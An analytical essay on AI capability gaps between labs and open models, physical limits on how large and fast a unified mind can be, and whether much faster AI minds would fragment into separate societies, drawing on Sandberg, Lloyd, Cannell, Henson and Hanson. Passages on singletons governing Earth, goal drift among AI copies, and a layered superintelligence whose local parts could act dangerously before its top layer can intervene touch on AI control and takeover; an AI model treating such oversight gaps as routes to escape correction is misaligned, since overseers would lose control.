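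Other rankings put different companies in front, and no company clearly leads in all of them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Later in November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, though the model did poorly at software engineering.

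Estimates for open-weight models vary more. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) measures how long open models took to match each score first reached by a closed model on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones, probably because developers of open models had trained on the public questions or tuned their models to do well on them. In cybersecurity, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October.

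Open weights make it harder for a leader to get years ahead of everyone, because it cannot recall models that others have already downloaded. But they do not give every owner equal power, because running millions of copies still takes an enormous amount of computing hardware.

Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company found it noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one between two of its models earlier that year. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of Astra over possible cybersecurity risks.

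By November the hidden gap was reportedly much larger. Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones (Business Today, *'Stop training new models'*). An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them, a version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

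Safeguards can also hide how capable a commercially available model is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 redirected about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index to an older, weaker model. Outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

Some errors instead make open models look further behind than they are. *How far behind are open models?* warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which lowers their scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the questions in one of the private benchmarks, which may have raised its scores.

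Public tests probably understate how far the leading companies are ahead of open-weight developers. They show much less about the gap between the leading companies, because each holds models back. Two companies can have equal public scores even though one has released its best model and the other has withheld a model that is six months more advanced. The second company can use that model to speed up its own research, and its rivals cannot rent the model or train their own on its answers.

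## How large can one mind be before light delays slow it down?

An AI that won a race with its rivals, or grew by copying itself, could end up running on machines all over the planet. If the parts of a single mind need each other's latest results, those machines would form one mind only if signals could pass between them quickly enough. The faster the mind thinks, the shorter the delays must be.

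### The delay ratio

The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), compares the time a signal needs to cross a system with the time the system needs for one step of its processing. Dividing the first by the second gives the delay ratio:

*S* = length / (signal speed × step time)

Signals in a human brain travel at roughly 100 metres per second over about 10 centimetres, and a neuron needs about a millisecond per step:

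*S* = 0.1 m / (100 m/s × 0.001 s) = 1

When *S* is near 1, a result from any part of the system can reach any other part in time for the next step. When *S* is 1,000, a part that depends on a result from the far side must wait a thousand steps or continue without it.

The brain's value is a rough estimate. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* (2015), Sandberg gives a range of 0.1 to 10, because delays in the brain run from a few milliseconds to a tenth of a second. For a computer chip, he put *S* between 0.001 and 0.01 in 1999 and at about 0.3 in 2015. Speeding up a chip raises *S* even if its size stays the same.

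Single neurons work in milliseconds, but the whole brain takes a few tenths of a second to perceive something and respond. Light travels 30,000 kilometres in a tenth of a second. Sandberg concludes that a human-like mind running as software at normal human speed could extend about that far before delays began to slow it. Light in optical fibre can reach the far side of the Earth in a tenth of a second, so a single mind thinking at human speed could use data centres on every continent.

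A mind could be wider than 30,000 kilometres, but steps that involved all of it would take longer. At ten times that width, each would take at least a second. A mind that thinks faster has to be proportionally smaller to keep light delay the same fraction of each step. The limit is 30 kilometres at a thousand times human speed and 30 metres at a million times. All these distances halve if each step requires a signal and a reply.

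### Speed, heat and power

Light travels only a tiny distance in the time an electronic component takes to operate. It covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), as Sandberg (2018) points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. A designer who wants a mind to be both fast and powerful has to pack a great deal of computing into a small space and remove the heat it produces.

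Some of that heat is unavoidable. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Sandberg considers a material that holds a trillion bits per cubic centimetre and switches each of them 10¹⁵ times a second, which is about as fast as molecules can switch before their bonds break. If every switch erased a bit, each cubic centimetre would give off 2.8 million watts and vaporise. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, so powering each cubic centimetre would take 2,800 square metres of perfect solar panels.

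Reversible computing uses logical operations that can run backwards, so it erases far fewer bits. It must still produce some heat, because correcting an error means erasing the wrong value.

Larger machines are harder to cool because their volume grows faster than their surface. If a sphere in space produces *P* watts in each cubic metre and loses heat only by radiating it from a surface at temperature *T*, the two balance at a maximum radius of

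*R* = 3σ*T*⁴ / *P*

where σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Sandberg's 2015 essay assumes a surface at 3,600 kelvin, about the point at which any molecular material melts. A sphere producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre could then have a radius of 29 centimetres, and one producing as much heat per unit of volume as a human brain could reach two kilometres. Those figures are generous. At 400 kelvin, which is already hot for today's electronics, both radii would be about 6,600 times smaller, so the brain-like sphere would be 30 centimetres in radius.

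A machine can be larger if pumped coolant carries its heat to large external radiators. But the pipes take up room and push the computing parts further apart, which lengthens the light delays between them.

The alternative is to run the circuits slowly. With reversible circuits, halving the speed cuts the heat to a quarter. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this to circuits made of quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons. At full speed, a sphere of them could have a radius of up to 470 metres. At about 3% of full speed, it would produce a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre, so its radius could be up to 470 kilometres.

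The slow sphere would contain a billion times as many circuits and do about 30 million times as much computing in total, but it would be less unified. Each step would take 32 times as long, so the region that could stay synchronized would be 32 times as wide. Because the whole machine would be 1,000 times as wide, it would contain about 32,000 times as many separate regions. The slow sphere would suit someone who wanted the most computation, but getting quick answers to questions that cannot be divided up would call for a much smaller machine.

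### The limits of a one-litre computer

Making a machine small does not guarantee that its parts can keep up with one another. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated in 2000 what the laws of physics would allow a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre to do. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the time is shorter if the system has more energy. A computer with energy *E* can perform at most

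2*E* / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd takes *E* to be all the energy in the kilogram, from *E* = *mc*². The result is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, performed on about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

Dividing the energy among more components doesn't change the machine's total speed, because each component becomes slower. With all its memory in use, the machine could flip each bit about 10 billion times while a signal crossed its 10 centimetres, so its delay ratio is around 10 billion even though it is no bigger than a human brain. It would also be extremely hot, and Lloyd estimates that correcting its errors would require a throughput of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

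Compressing the machine would shorten the delays between its parts and let them work in step again. Lloyd considers the extreme case, in which the kilogram becomes a black hole about 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius. It could perform as many operations per second as before, and its delay ratio would be about 0.2, so every bit could affect every other within a single step. But its memory would fall to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, or five thousand terabytes, and nobody knows whether a black hole can be made to compute at all.

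Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes theoretical quantum systems whose computing speed can rise without limit while their energy stays low. Jordan argues that any ceiling on speed also needs limits on information density and on how fast information can travel. Lloyd's 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ might therefore not be a true maximum. However, faster computing would not make a large unified mind easier to build, because shorter steps increase the delay ratio.

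A more realistic machine would store one bit per atom and perform about 10¹⁵ operations per bit each second, which Lloyd thinks ordinary matter might allow. Light crosses 10 centimetres in a third of a nanosecond, so *S* would still be about 300,000.

### Computers the size of planets

The strength of its material limits how large a solid machine can be, even if it stays cool. The pressure at the centre of a sphere rises with the square of its radius, and Sandberg estimates that the bonds in diamond would give way at about 1.6 million atmospheres. A solid ball of diamond-like material could therefore have a radius of at most 9,760 kilometres, about one and a half times the Earth's. Halving the density would double the possible radius and quadruple the mass, but light would take twice as long to cross the machine.

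Light takes 0.065 seconds to cross the largest solid ball, so the whole ball could take part in about 15 steps per second. Each step would be slightly shorter than the tenth of a second used to calculate the 30,000-kilometre limit. A planet-sized machine could therefore be a single mind that thinks at about human speed but does far more in each step. It could not stay synchronized if its components ran at anything close to their full speed.

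Sandberg illustrates this with an imaginary computer called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere 9,000 kilometres in radius, built from processors 0.3 millimetres wide. Each processor takes a step every picosecond (a trillionth of a second), which is the time light takes to cross it, so its delay ratio is 1. Between processors on different sides of Zeus, the ratio is about 40 billion.

Only one in a hundred of Zeus's links would run a long way, but those links would fill nearly the whole interior, with the processors in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface. Zeus would have almost twice the mass of the Earth, but at Sandberg's chosen temperature of 4 kelvin, it could radiate only 10 billion watts, about the electrical output of ten large nuclear reactors.

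His other two examples avoid some of these problems. Uranos is a swarm of machines around a star, about as far from it as the Earth is from the Sun. It has plenty of power and surface area for cooling. Chronos is a sphere of quark matter, far denser than anything made of atoms, whose components complete a step in about the time light takes to cross a proton.

| System | Width | Step time | Delay ratio |
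|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10 cm | 1 millisecond | about 1 |
| Lloyd's one-litre computer | 10 cm | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds | 10 billion |
| Zeus | 18,000 km | 1 picosecond | 40 billion |
| Uranos | 300 million km | 1 picosecond | 700 trillion |
| Chronos | 200 km | 10⁻²⁴ seconds | 300 billion billion |

Chronos is over a million times narrower than Uranos but has the higher ratio because its steps take much less time. A builder could bring *S* down to 1 by slowing any of these machines, but each step would then run at a small fraction of its original speed.

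### How far apart could an AI model's chips be?

Similar calculations are possible for current AI systems. A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones, and it normally has to finish one token before starting the next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a model that produces more than 1,000 tokens per second. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reports the same speed for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 750 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026).

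A model that generates 1,000 tokens per second produces one token in the time light takes to travel 300 kilometres, so it might seem that its chips could be in different cities.

A model produces each token in many steps, passing its data through a series of layers. To produce tokens quickly, engineers split every layer among several chips, which have to add up their partial results before any of them can continue. *SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these exchanges per layer. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models tested in the paper, is small by current standards and has 32 layers, so its chips exchange results 64 times for every token.

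Dividing 300 kilometres by 64 gives 4.7 kilometres per exchange. A chip has to request data and then receive it, so the chips can be at most 2.3 kilometres apart. That leaves no time for calculation. If signals may spend only a tenth of the time travelling, the limit falls to about 230 metres, or 160 metres over optical fibre. Models with more layers would need their chips even closer together. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on how fast models can generate text, assumes three exchanges per layer, which would reduce all these distances by a third.

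Present systems are much smaller than that, and light delay is not yet what slows them down. Taneja and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on eight chips in one machine, where it took 1.43 milliseconds per token. A typical exchange of data between the chips took 5.1 microseconds, long enough for light to travel 1.5 kilometres. The chips spent 3.15 of those microseconds confirming to one another, before and after the data moved, that all were ready to continue. Taneja and colleagues cut the exchange to 2.4 microseconds with three changes. Each chip alternates between two areas of memory, so it no longer has to wait for the others to finish reading before it writes new data. The switch that connects the chips adds up their partial results. Each chip also starts fetching data before the others confirm that theirs is ready, then checks afterwards that it was.

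Other equipment also adds delays. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) assumes that a signal takes 300 nanoseconds to get through a switch, long enough for light to travel 90 metres. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) found that communication between chips could take up 30% to 40% of the time needed to generate text. Engineers can therefore speed up models for some time before light becomes the main obstacle inside a single rack. But every improvement shortens the step, which reduces the distance at which light delay starts to matter.

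The distance also depends on how engineers divide the model. If they put the first 16 layers at one site and the last 16 at another, the sites would exchange only one message in each direction per token, and could be 15 kilometres apart before signal delay added a tenth to the time. But Taneja and colleagues note that this arrangement doesn't make any individual token faster, because one half of the model has to finish before the other can begin.

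A model can also work on several tokens at once. In Xiaomi's system, a small model predicts a block of upcoming tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If each pass confirmed five tokens, the system could produce 1,000 tokens per second with five-millisecond passes, and its chips could be five times as far apart. In both cases, the chips can be farther apart because the model's parts exchange data less often.

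### A mind the size of the solar system

The astronomer Gregory Laughlin, writing in Nautilus, counts how many times signals could cross a mind in its lifetime. A nerve signal takes about a millisecond to cross a human brain, so a lifetime contains about two trillion crossings. Laughlin claims that a brain the size of the solar system, with signals moving at the speed of light, would need longer than the age of the universe to make as many crossings.

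Whether Laughlin's claim is true depends on where the solar system ends. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and dividing that by two trillion crossings gives about 60 hours per crossing. In that time light travels about 440 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so the claim is right only for a brain wider than that.

| Edge of the brain | Width (Earth–Sun distances) | Time to cross | Time for two trillion crossings |
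|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's orbit | 2 | 17 minutes | 63 million years |
| Neptune's orbit | 60 | 8.3 hours | 1.9 billion years |
| Where the solar wind stops | about 240 | 33 hours | 7.6 billion years |
| Outer Oort cloud of comets | roughly 200,000 | 3 years | 6 trillion years |

A brain that reached only as far as the planets could have had several times as many signal crossings as a human brain has in a lifetime. Laughlin's figure for a galaxy-sized brain also looks too low. He allows about 10,000 crossings since the galaxy formed, but a disc 100,000 light-years wide would allow around 130,000. Both numbers are tiny compared with the two trillion crossings in a human lifetime, so his conclusion holds for galaxies.

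Laughlin infers that minds as complex as ours are unlikely to exist on scales much larger than a star, because they would not have had time to do anything. This argument applies to minds that might already have evolved, but a machine built on purpose would not need time to evolve. Laughlin also counts only thoughts that involve the entire brain, not what its parts could work out on their own between messages.

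### Layered minds

Human brains already rely on local thinking of this kind. If you touch a hot pan, a circuit through your spinal cord pulls your hand away before you feel the pain. Deliberation takes seconds and mostly corrects or redirects actions that faster systems have begun. Sandberg says this is how people can react quickly although their brains as a whole are slow. He adds that people seldom notice this, because they believe they consciously started actions that began several hundred milliseconds before they were aware of them.

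Sandberg conjectures that a mind with more layers could be much larger without losing its unity at the top. Its highest layers would be very slow, but they would seem to themselves to act in real time because the fast layers below would do most of the processing. His 2015 essay describes the same design as a hierarchy of subsystems, each of which stays synchronized internally and communicates with the others over longer periods.

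Suppose a layered mind filled the orbit of Neptune, and each layer had a delay ratio of 1. A part 300 metres wide could take a step every microsecond, and a network covering a planet could take one roughly every tenth of a second. The top layer would take one every 8.3 hours, or about 1,050 a year. Each 300-metre part would take 30 billion steps in the time the top layer took one.

How well this works depends on the task, as two examples from Sandberg's 2018 paper show. A million processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Most of that work can happen locally, with only a few totals travelling far. Calculating how three stars will move under one another's gravity means working out each moment from the one before, so a processor on another planet cannot usefully start on a later part of the problem. A layered mind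 could use everything inside Neptune's orbit for the first kind of task, but would be no better than its best local part for the second.

The comparison with reflexes also becomes weaker at this size. A person's deliberation is perhaps a hundred times slower than a reflex, whereas the top layer here is 30 billion times slower than a local part. Unlike a spinal cord, a 300-metre part of this mind might itself be a superintelligence, and could form and carry out its own plans before the top layer had taken another step.

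Sandberg points out that people still experience themselves as one mind after surgeons have cut the nerve fibres joining the two halves of their brain. This is weak evidence that a divided system remains one mind, because in laboratory tests one half of such a patient's brain can respond to a picture that the other half has not seen and cannot name. A layered mind might likewise feel unified to its top layer while its parts were thinking separately.

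Most of the thinking in the mind inside Neptune's orbit happens in an enormous number of local minds, which act as one mind only at the slower pace of the top layer. The local minds could still share one set of goals, since each could carry its own copy. A single authority could also make any decision that can wait a day, such as how much sunlight each part may use next year. But if a local mind did something dangerous within an hour, the top layer would find out too late to prevent it.

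## Would much faster thought split the world into many societies?

Separate minds need to communicate, even though they don't have to synchronise their thinking. In 2011, the programmer Jacob Cannell argued that communication delays alone could break up a world of AI systems. If the systems thought fast enough, messages across the Earth would seem so slow to them that every city, or even every building, would develop its own civilisation.

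### Cannell's argument

Cannell applies the delay ratio to a society instead of a mind. News carried on foot took months to cross a continent, or more than a billion of a neuron's one-millisecond steps. New words and beliefs arose within each group far faster than they could reach distant groups, so cultures split and dialects became separate languages. Within about six thousand years, one ancestral language had produced languages as different as Irish, Russian and Hindi.

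Horses, books and printing brought distant people into closer contact, and cheap telecommunications brought them much closer still. A message now crosses the world in at most a few hundred neural steps, and Cannell thinks cultures have begun to converge.

Electronic minds could reverse this, because thought can speed up and light cannot. If a mind runs *k* times as fast as a human, a delay of *t* seconds feels to it like

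subjective delay = *k* × *t*

Cannell expects brain-like electronic minds to speed up thought by a factor of a million, and better designs to speed it up by a factor of a billion. He concludes that at such speeds a strong singleton, a world government or a modern global market would be unlikely or impossible.

The subjective delays in the table are for messages sent through optical fibre.

| Speed-up factor | Distance light travels per subjective second | Subjective delay to the far side of the Earth | Cannell's comparison |
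|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 km | 0.1 seconds | Today |
| 1,000 | 300 km | 100 seconds | – |
| 1 million | 300 m | 28 hours | Before the telegraph, as in the Roman Empire |
| 1 billion | 30 cm | 3.2 years | Prehistory |

Cannell gives the last distance as 3 metres, which is ten times too large. He also imagines a mind a billion times faster than a human's filling a desktop computer case, but a signal would take more than a subjective second to cross a case 40 centimetres wide. The 30-metre limit for a mind a million times faster falls to 3 centimetres for one a billion times faster.

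His historical comparison makes a million-fold speed-up sound more isolating than it would be. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) describes how steamships took 7 to 15 days to carry news between the United States and Britain until July 1866, when a transatlantic telegraph cable cut the delay to one day. A delay of 28 hours is therefore similar to the delay just after the cable opened. A billion-fold speed-up would be much more isolating, since the far side of the Earth would seem almost as distant as the nearest star does to us.

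### Henson's undersea communities

The engineer Keith Henson reaches a similar conclusion in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*. He assumes that people whose minds run on computers would want conversational pauses of no more than two subjective seconds. At human speed, they could be up to 300,000 kilometres apart, but at a million times that speed they would have to be within 300 metres of each other.

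Henson therefore imagines communities living in hollow spheres 300 metres wide, sunk in the deep ocean to keep them cool. If each mind occupies a cube 10 centimetres across, one layer of cubes around the sphere holds 28 million minds. At 20 kilowatts each, they would use about as much power as 570 large nuclear reactors produce.

Every tenfold increase in speed shrinks the sphere to a tenth of its width and cuts its surface area, and so its population, by a factor of 100. A community running at 100,000 times human speed could have 2.8 billion members, while one running at 100 million times human speed could have only 2,800.

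Some of Henson's longer delays are wrong. For minds running a million times faster than ours, he gives round-trip signal times of three days across the Earth, two months to the Moon and 2,169 years to the far side of the Earth's orbit. The correct figures for signals in a vacuum are 1.5 days, one month and 63 years. The last error matters most, because Henson doubts that a single polity could wait 2,000 years for an answer. Waiting 63 years would be awkward, but many states have lasted several times that long.

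In *Henson On Ems*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson replies that the distance at which people can talk comfortably has never much affected the size of cultures. Some cultures held together when messages took weeks, and many cultures remain distinct today even though their members could phone one another. He expects fast minds to form some groups small enough for easy conversation, but also to have important dealings over longer distances.

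### Trade with old news

The cotton trade that Steinwender studied offers a test of Cannell's claim about markets. Cotton made up more than half of American exports in the mid-nineteenth century. Merchants in New York had to buy it without knowing what it would sell for in Liverpool, and their latest news of prices there was usually about ten days old. They allowed for this delay when they forecast prices.

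Steinwender estimates that the telegraph brought gains worth 8% of the value of American cotton exports, mostly because merchants could match shipments to demand from week to week. The old delay had therefore made a large and busy market modestly less efficient.

A paper that Paul Krugman wrote in 1978, partly as a joke, shows how such a tax grows with distance. Krugman (2010), in *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, imagines a merchant who ships goods to another planet, exchanges them for local goods and brings those home. The voyage takes *N* years each way. The merchant could have stayed at home and earned interest at a rate *r*, so the trade is worthwhile only if the relative prices of the two goods differ between the planets by a factor of at least

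(1 + *r*)^(2*N*)

Under competition, prices on the two planets would differ by this factor even if transport had no other cost, but interest rates would become equal. The formula counts years as measured on the planets, even if much less time passes on a fast ship, because money left at home would earn interest over those years.

Sandberg applies this to fast computers that are too far apart to stay synchronized. Interest rates would be the same everywhere, but the price of information could vary from place to place. Suppose fast minds on opposite sides of the Earth trade designs and software, and interest is 5% per subjective year. At a million-fold speed-up, a signal's round trip takes 2.3 subjective days and the price gap is 0.03%. At a billion-fold speed-up, the trip takes 6.3 subjective years and the gap is 36%. A 36% gap would be a heavy cost, but plenty of trade could survive it.

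Physical goods are a harder case because a ship that takes ten days each way would be gone for 55,000 subjective years at a million-fold speed-up. No trade could cover 5% annual interest for that long. But interest rates depend on how fast an economy can grow, and factories cannot speed up as much as thought. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects an economy of emulated human minds, or "ems", to double every few weeks, roughly the time a factory needs to produce its own mass in goods. Goods would then have to sell for about twice their original price to justify the 20-day round trip, so merchants might still ship valuable goods but would make heavy ones locally.

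### Could one government still cover the Earth?

Delay is more dangerous to a government than to a market. Sandberg points out that an empire cannot function if a rebellious province can build its defences before troops arrive from the capital. If thought speeds up but messages do not, a province can organise a revolt faster. The capital also has more reason to let local officials act on their own, which might make it easier for them to break away.

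In *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel examined 20 empires and concluded that an empire's edge usually lay about 14 days' travel from its capital. For minds running a million times faster than ours, a light-speed signal could travel 363,000 kilometres in 14 subjective days, nearly as far as the Moon. For minds running a billion times faster, it could travel only 363 kilometres.

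If the same rule held for fast minds, a world government would be possible at a million-fold speed-up but not at a billion-fold one. However, the rule has large exceptions, such as Spain and Britain, which ruled much more distant territories by appointing viceroys. Marchetti and Ausubel's explanation for the rule, that people must renew their submission to a chief every lunar month, is also speculative.

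The rule is about travel time, and the signal can carry an order but not soldiers or weapons. They would still need hours to cross the Earth, or more than a thousand subjective years at a million-fold speed-up. But rebels would also have to wait for their factories and machines, so faster thought would help them plan much more than it would help them arm themselves.

### Patience and expansion

Cannell also predicts that fast minds would lose interest in space. A journey to another star would take so many subjective years that they would always have something better to do at home. He suggests this could explain why we see no alien civilisations.

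Readers objected that Cannell had assumed AIs would be as impatient as humans. An AI that needs an answer from far away could pause until it arrives, or work on something else. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains why slowing down could also save money. An emulated mind running at half speed needs about half as much computing power but the same memory, so slowing down keeps cutting its costs until memory becomes the main expense.

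The economist Tyler Cowen describes a similar kind of patience in the Marginal Revolution post *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008). Time passes more slowly on a ship travelling close to the speed of light, so someone could leave a penny in a savings account, take a fast flight and return as a billionaire, having aged very little. At 5% interest, that would take about 520 years on Earth. Pausing a mind would skip the same years for the price of storage instead of fuel.

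Another reader argued that an AI's concern for the future should depend on how long it expects to exist and how far ahead it can forecast, not on how many thoughts it has per day. Sandberg's paper gives Cannell some support, because fast change makes the future harder to predict, and a plan to settle another planet may fail if funding and technology keep changing before the settlement is finished. But this is a problem of uncertainty, and a patient AI could still choose a plan robust enough to withstand it.

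Pausing for replies is a weaker answer to the argument about divergence. It prevents divergence only if every city pauses, because a city that keeps thinking while another waits will keep changing.

A singleton that already controlled the Earth could cap the speed of thought to keep the planet governable. Sandberg notes that governments can impose speed limits, such as delays on stock exchanges. Without a singleton, competition would push speeds up, since in a contest where the fastest wins everything, each competitor has a reason to run faster than is efficient.

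Cannell's prediction about space also conflicts with his prediction about diversity. Suppose fast thought creates ten million independent societies, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to expand beyond the Earth. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. The more independent societies there are, the harder it is to believe that all of them will stay at home.

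A few expanding societies could eventually control far more matter and energy than all the others. In a comment on Henson's essay, Tim Freeman points out that small communities could fill the universe by founding more small communities, though he expects the result to be "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms". If every colony came from one society and kept its goals, the expansion would instead reduce the diversity that fast thought had created.

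### Knowledge, culture and goals

Cannell's historical evidence concerns languages and beliefs that diverged when messages were slow. But those messages also carried very little, since a rider could bring only a few letters. A cable can carry an entire library, so fast minds on opposite sides of the Earth could read everything the other side had written up to about a subjective day earlier.

They would need much better cables, because faster thought also makes bandwidth seem smaller. Cannell puts the capacity of all transatlantic cables in 2011 at about 8 terabits per second. To billion-fold minds that would be 8 kilobits per subjective second, slower than an old dial-up modem. Copying a mind of 100 terabytes would take 100 seconds, or 3,200 subjective years. (Cannell's own estimate of hundreds of thousands of years is too high.)

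Engineers can increase bandwidth, however. Sandberg cites a trend of internet users' connection speeds growing 50% a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase would take 34 years. He adds that computing power has grown slightly faster than bandwidth, so people can produce data faster than they can send it. Distant societies might therefore continue to know different things even if they shared as much as they could.

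Differences in knowledge and culture need not produce different goals. The peoples of the Americas and Eurasia had almost no contact for more than 10,000 years. They developed different languages and religions, but people on both sides still wanted food, status and safety for their children, because the genes behind those desires had changed little. A shared culture does not guarantee shared goals either. The American colonists who rebelled against Britain in 1775 mostly spoke the same language as the British and read many of the same books.

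AIs could copy their goals more exactly than genes copy human desires, but faster thought might still put those goals at risk. Sandberg argues that a person or organisation has a "change budget", meaning that it can absorb only so much change before it becomes something else. A mind running a million times faster than a human's could have a million years of experience in one year. If experience can alter its goals, they could change a great deal in that time, even if all its copies were in the same room.

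Distance adds to this risk by delaying corrections. Suppose two groups of copies on opposite sides of the Earth continuously compare their goals and correct any differences. A change in one group could go uncorrected for about 2.3 subjective days if the copies think a million times faster than humans, or 6.3 subjective years if they think a billion times faster. Some organisations change their basic aims within six years, though few do so within two days.

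Culture may diverge much sooner. Hanson expects newly copied teams of ems to develop distinct cultures quickly, even though their members start out identical. Human teams in the same building similarly develop their own jokes and habits. Most of the diversity Cannell describes could therefore appear without any light delay, and under one government.

### How fast would minds run?

Hanson gets his estimate of a million-fold speed-up by comparing neurons with electronics. According to *Scales*, a chapter of his book, a neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about 10 billion times as fast. If a computer needed 10,000 of those cycles to calculate whether a neuron should fire, it could run an emulated brain about a million times as fast as a real one.

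Hanson expects cost to rise in proportion to speed up to roughly that point. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he suggests that costs then rise faster and become infinite at some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed. Cannell's most extreme case is therefore at the maximum Hanson suggests.

Even a mind a million times faster than a human's would be an odd choice for most jobs, since the same money could run a million minds at human speed. Extra speed is most valuable when work is hard to divide. Hanson gives the example of one very fast manager who fills a thousand management positions, which removes the need for meetings among a thousand managers. Minds that control physical machines gain little from thinking much faster than the machines can move.

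Minds that work together also have a reason to slow down. Hanson expects most ems to run at about 1,000 times human speed, which would let them meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays if they were within 15 kilometres of each other. *Variations*, a later chapter, puts the typical speed within a factor of four of that figure and predicts that it will fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. Hanson's ems choose their speed partly to stay in touch with a large city, whereas Cannell treats speed as fixed and has societies shrink to fit it.

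For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a message to the far side of the Earth would take 100 subjective seconds, which would prevent natural conversation but little else. Hanson does agree with Cannell that fast minds would have little interest in space travel, because physical journeys would seem extremely slow to them.

Heat also makes the highest speeds harder to reach. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so one running a million times as fast would use 20 million watts if it were no more efficient. Henson's figure of 20 kilowatts assumes that computers will need only a thousandth of the energy for the same thinking. Even with that improvement, a billion-fold mind would need 20 million watts, and light delay would confine it to a cube about 3 centimetres wide. Cooling it with water that warmed by 5°C would take nearly 1,000 litres per second, flowing through the cube at about a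 kilometre per second. A mind that needed far fewer operations than a brain might avoid this problem, but an emulation could not.

Today's AI models run much more slowly. *Latency Is Cognition*, a chapter of the online guide *From Sand to Superintelligence*, gives a typical speed of about 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens per second, and the fastest systems produce around 1,000 tokens per second. A person speaks at about three tokens per second, so these models write roughly 6 to 300 times as fast. This is only a rough measure of the speed of thought, since a model may need thousands of tokens for something a person sees at a glance, or one token for something that would take a person an hour.

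By the same measure, a million-fold speed-up would require three million tokens per second. Light travels 100 metres in the time available for each token. If the model's chips had to exchange results 64 times per token, as those running the small Llama model do, they would have to be within 80 centimetres of one another even if their calculations took no time.

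## What do fast markets and distributed computers show about delay?

Cannell argues that delay would split up a world of fast-thinking minds. Nobody has built such minds, but signal delay already limits some machines. Trading programs react within millionths of a second to prices arriving from other cities. Databases keep copies of the same records on several continents, and AI developers have started to train single models across data centres that are far apart.

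### The best place to trade from

Some shares trade on two exchanges. If the prices differ, a trader can buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, which pushes the prices back together. The trader's computer has to receive both prices and send orders to both exchanges before the difference disappears.

Light takes 18.7 milliseconds to travel between New York and London, according to *Transmission of market orders through communication line with relativistic delay* (2020). A computer in New York that responds to a London price therefore cannot get an order back to London until 37.4 milliseconds after London set that price. A computer halfway between the two cities can respond to the same price with orders that reach both exchanges 18.7 milliseconds after London set it.

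Wissner-Gross and Freer (2010), in *Relativistic statistical arbitrage*, calculated the best position. When a price jumps away from its usual level, it tends to drift back, so the computer should be closer to the exchange whose price recovers faster. In the simplest case, its distance from exchange A, as a fraction of the distance between the exchanges, is

*a*_B / (*a*_A + *a*_B)

where *a*_A and *a*_B are the speeds at which the two prices recover. If New York's price recovered twice as fast as London's, the best site would be a third of the way from New York, near Newfoundland. Wissner-Gross and Freer mapped the best sites for every pair among 52 major exchanges, and many were in the ocean.

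A trader could instead put one computer at each exchange and have both follow a plan made in advance. But each computer might hold a large position that is safe only because the other holds the opposite one. Neither exchange could check this in time, so both would demand capital to cover the risk. The trader could reassure them by publishing the plan beforehand, but the computers would then have to follow it whatever happened locally. Two copies of one program can share a goal and a plan and still be unable to act as one mind when something unexpected happens.

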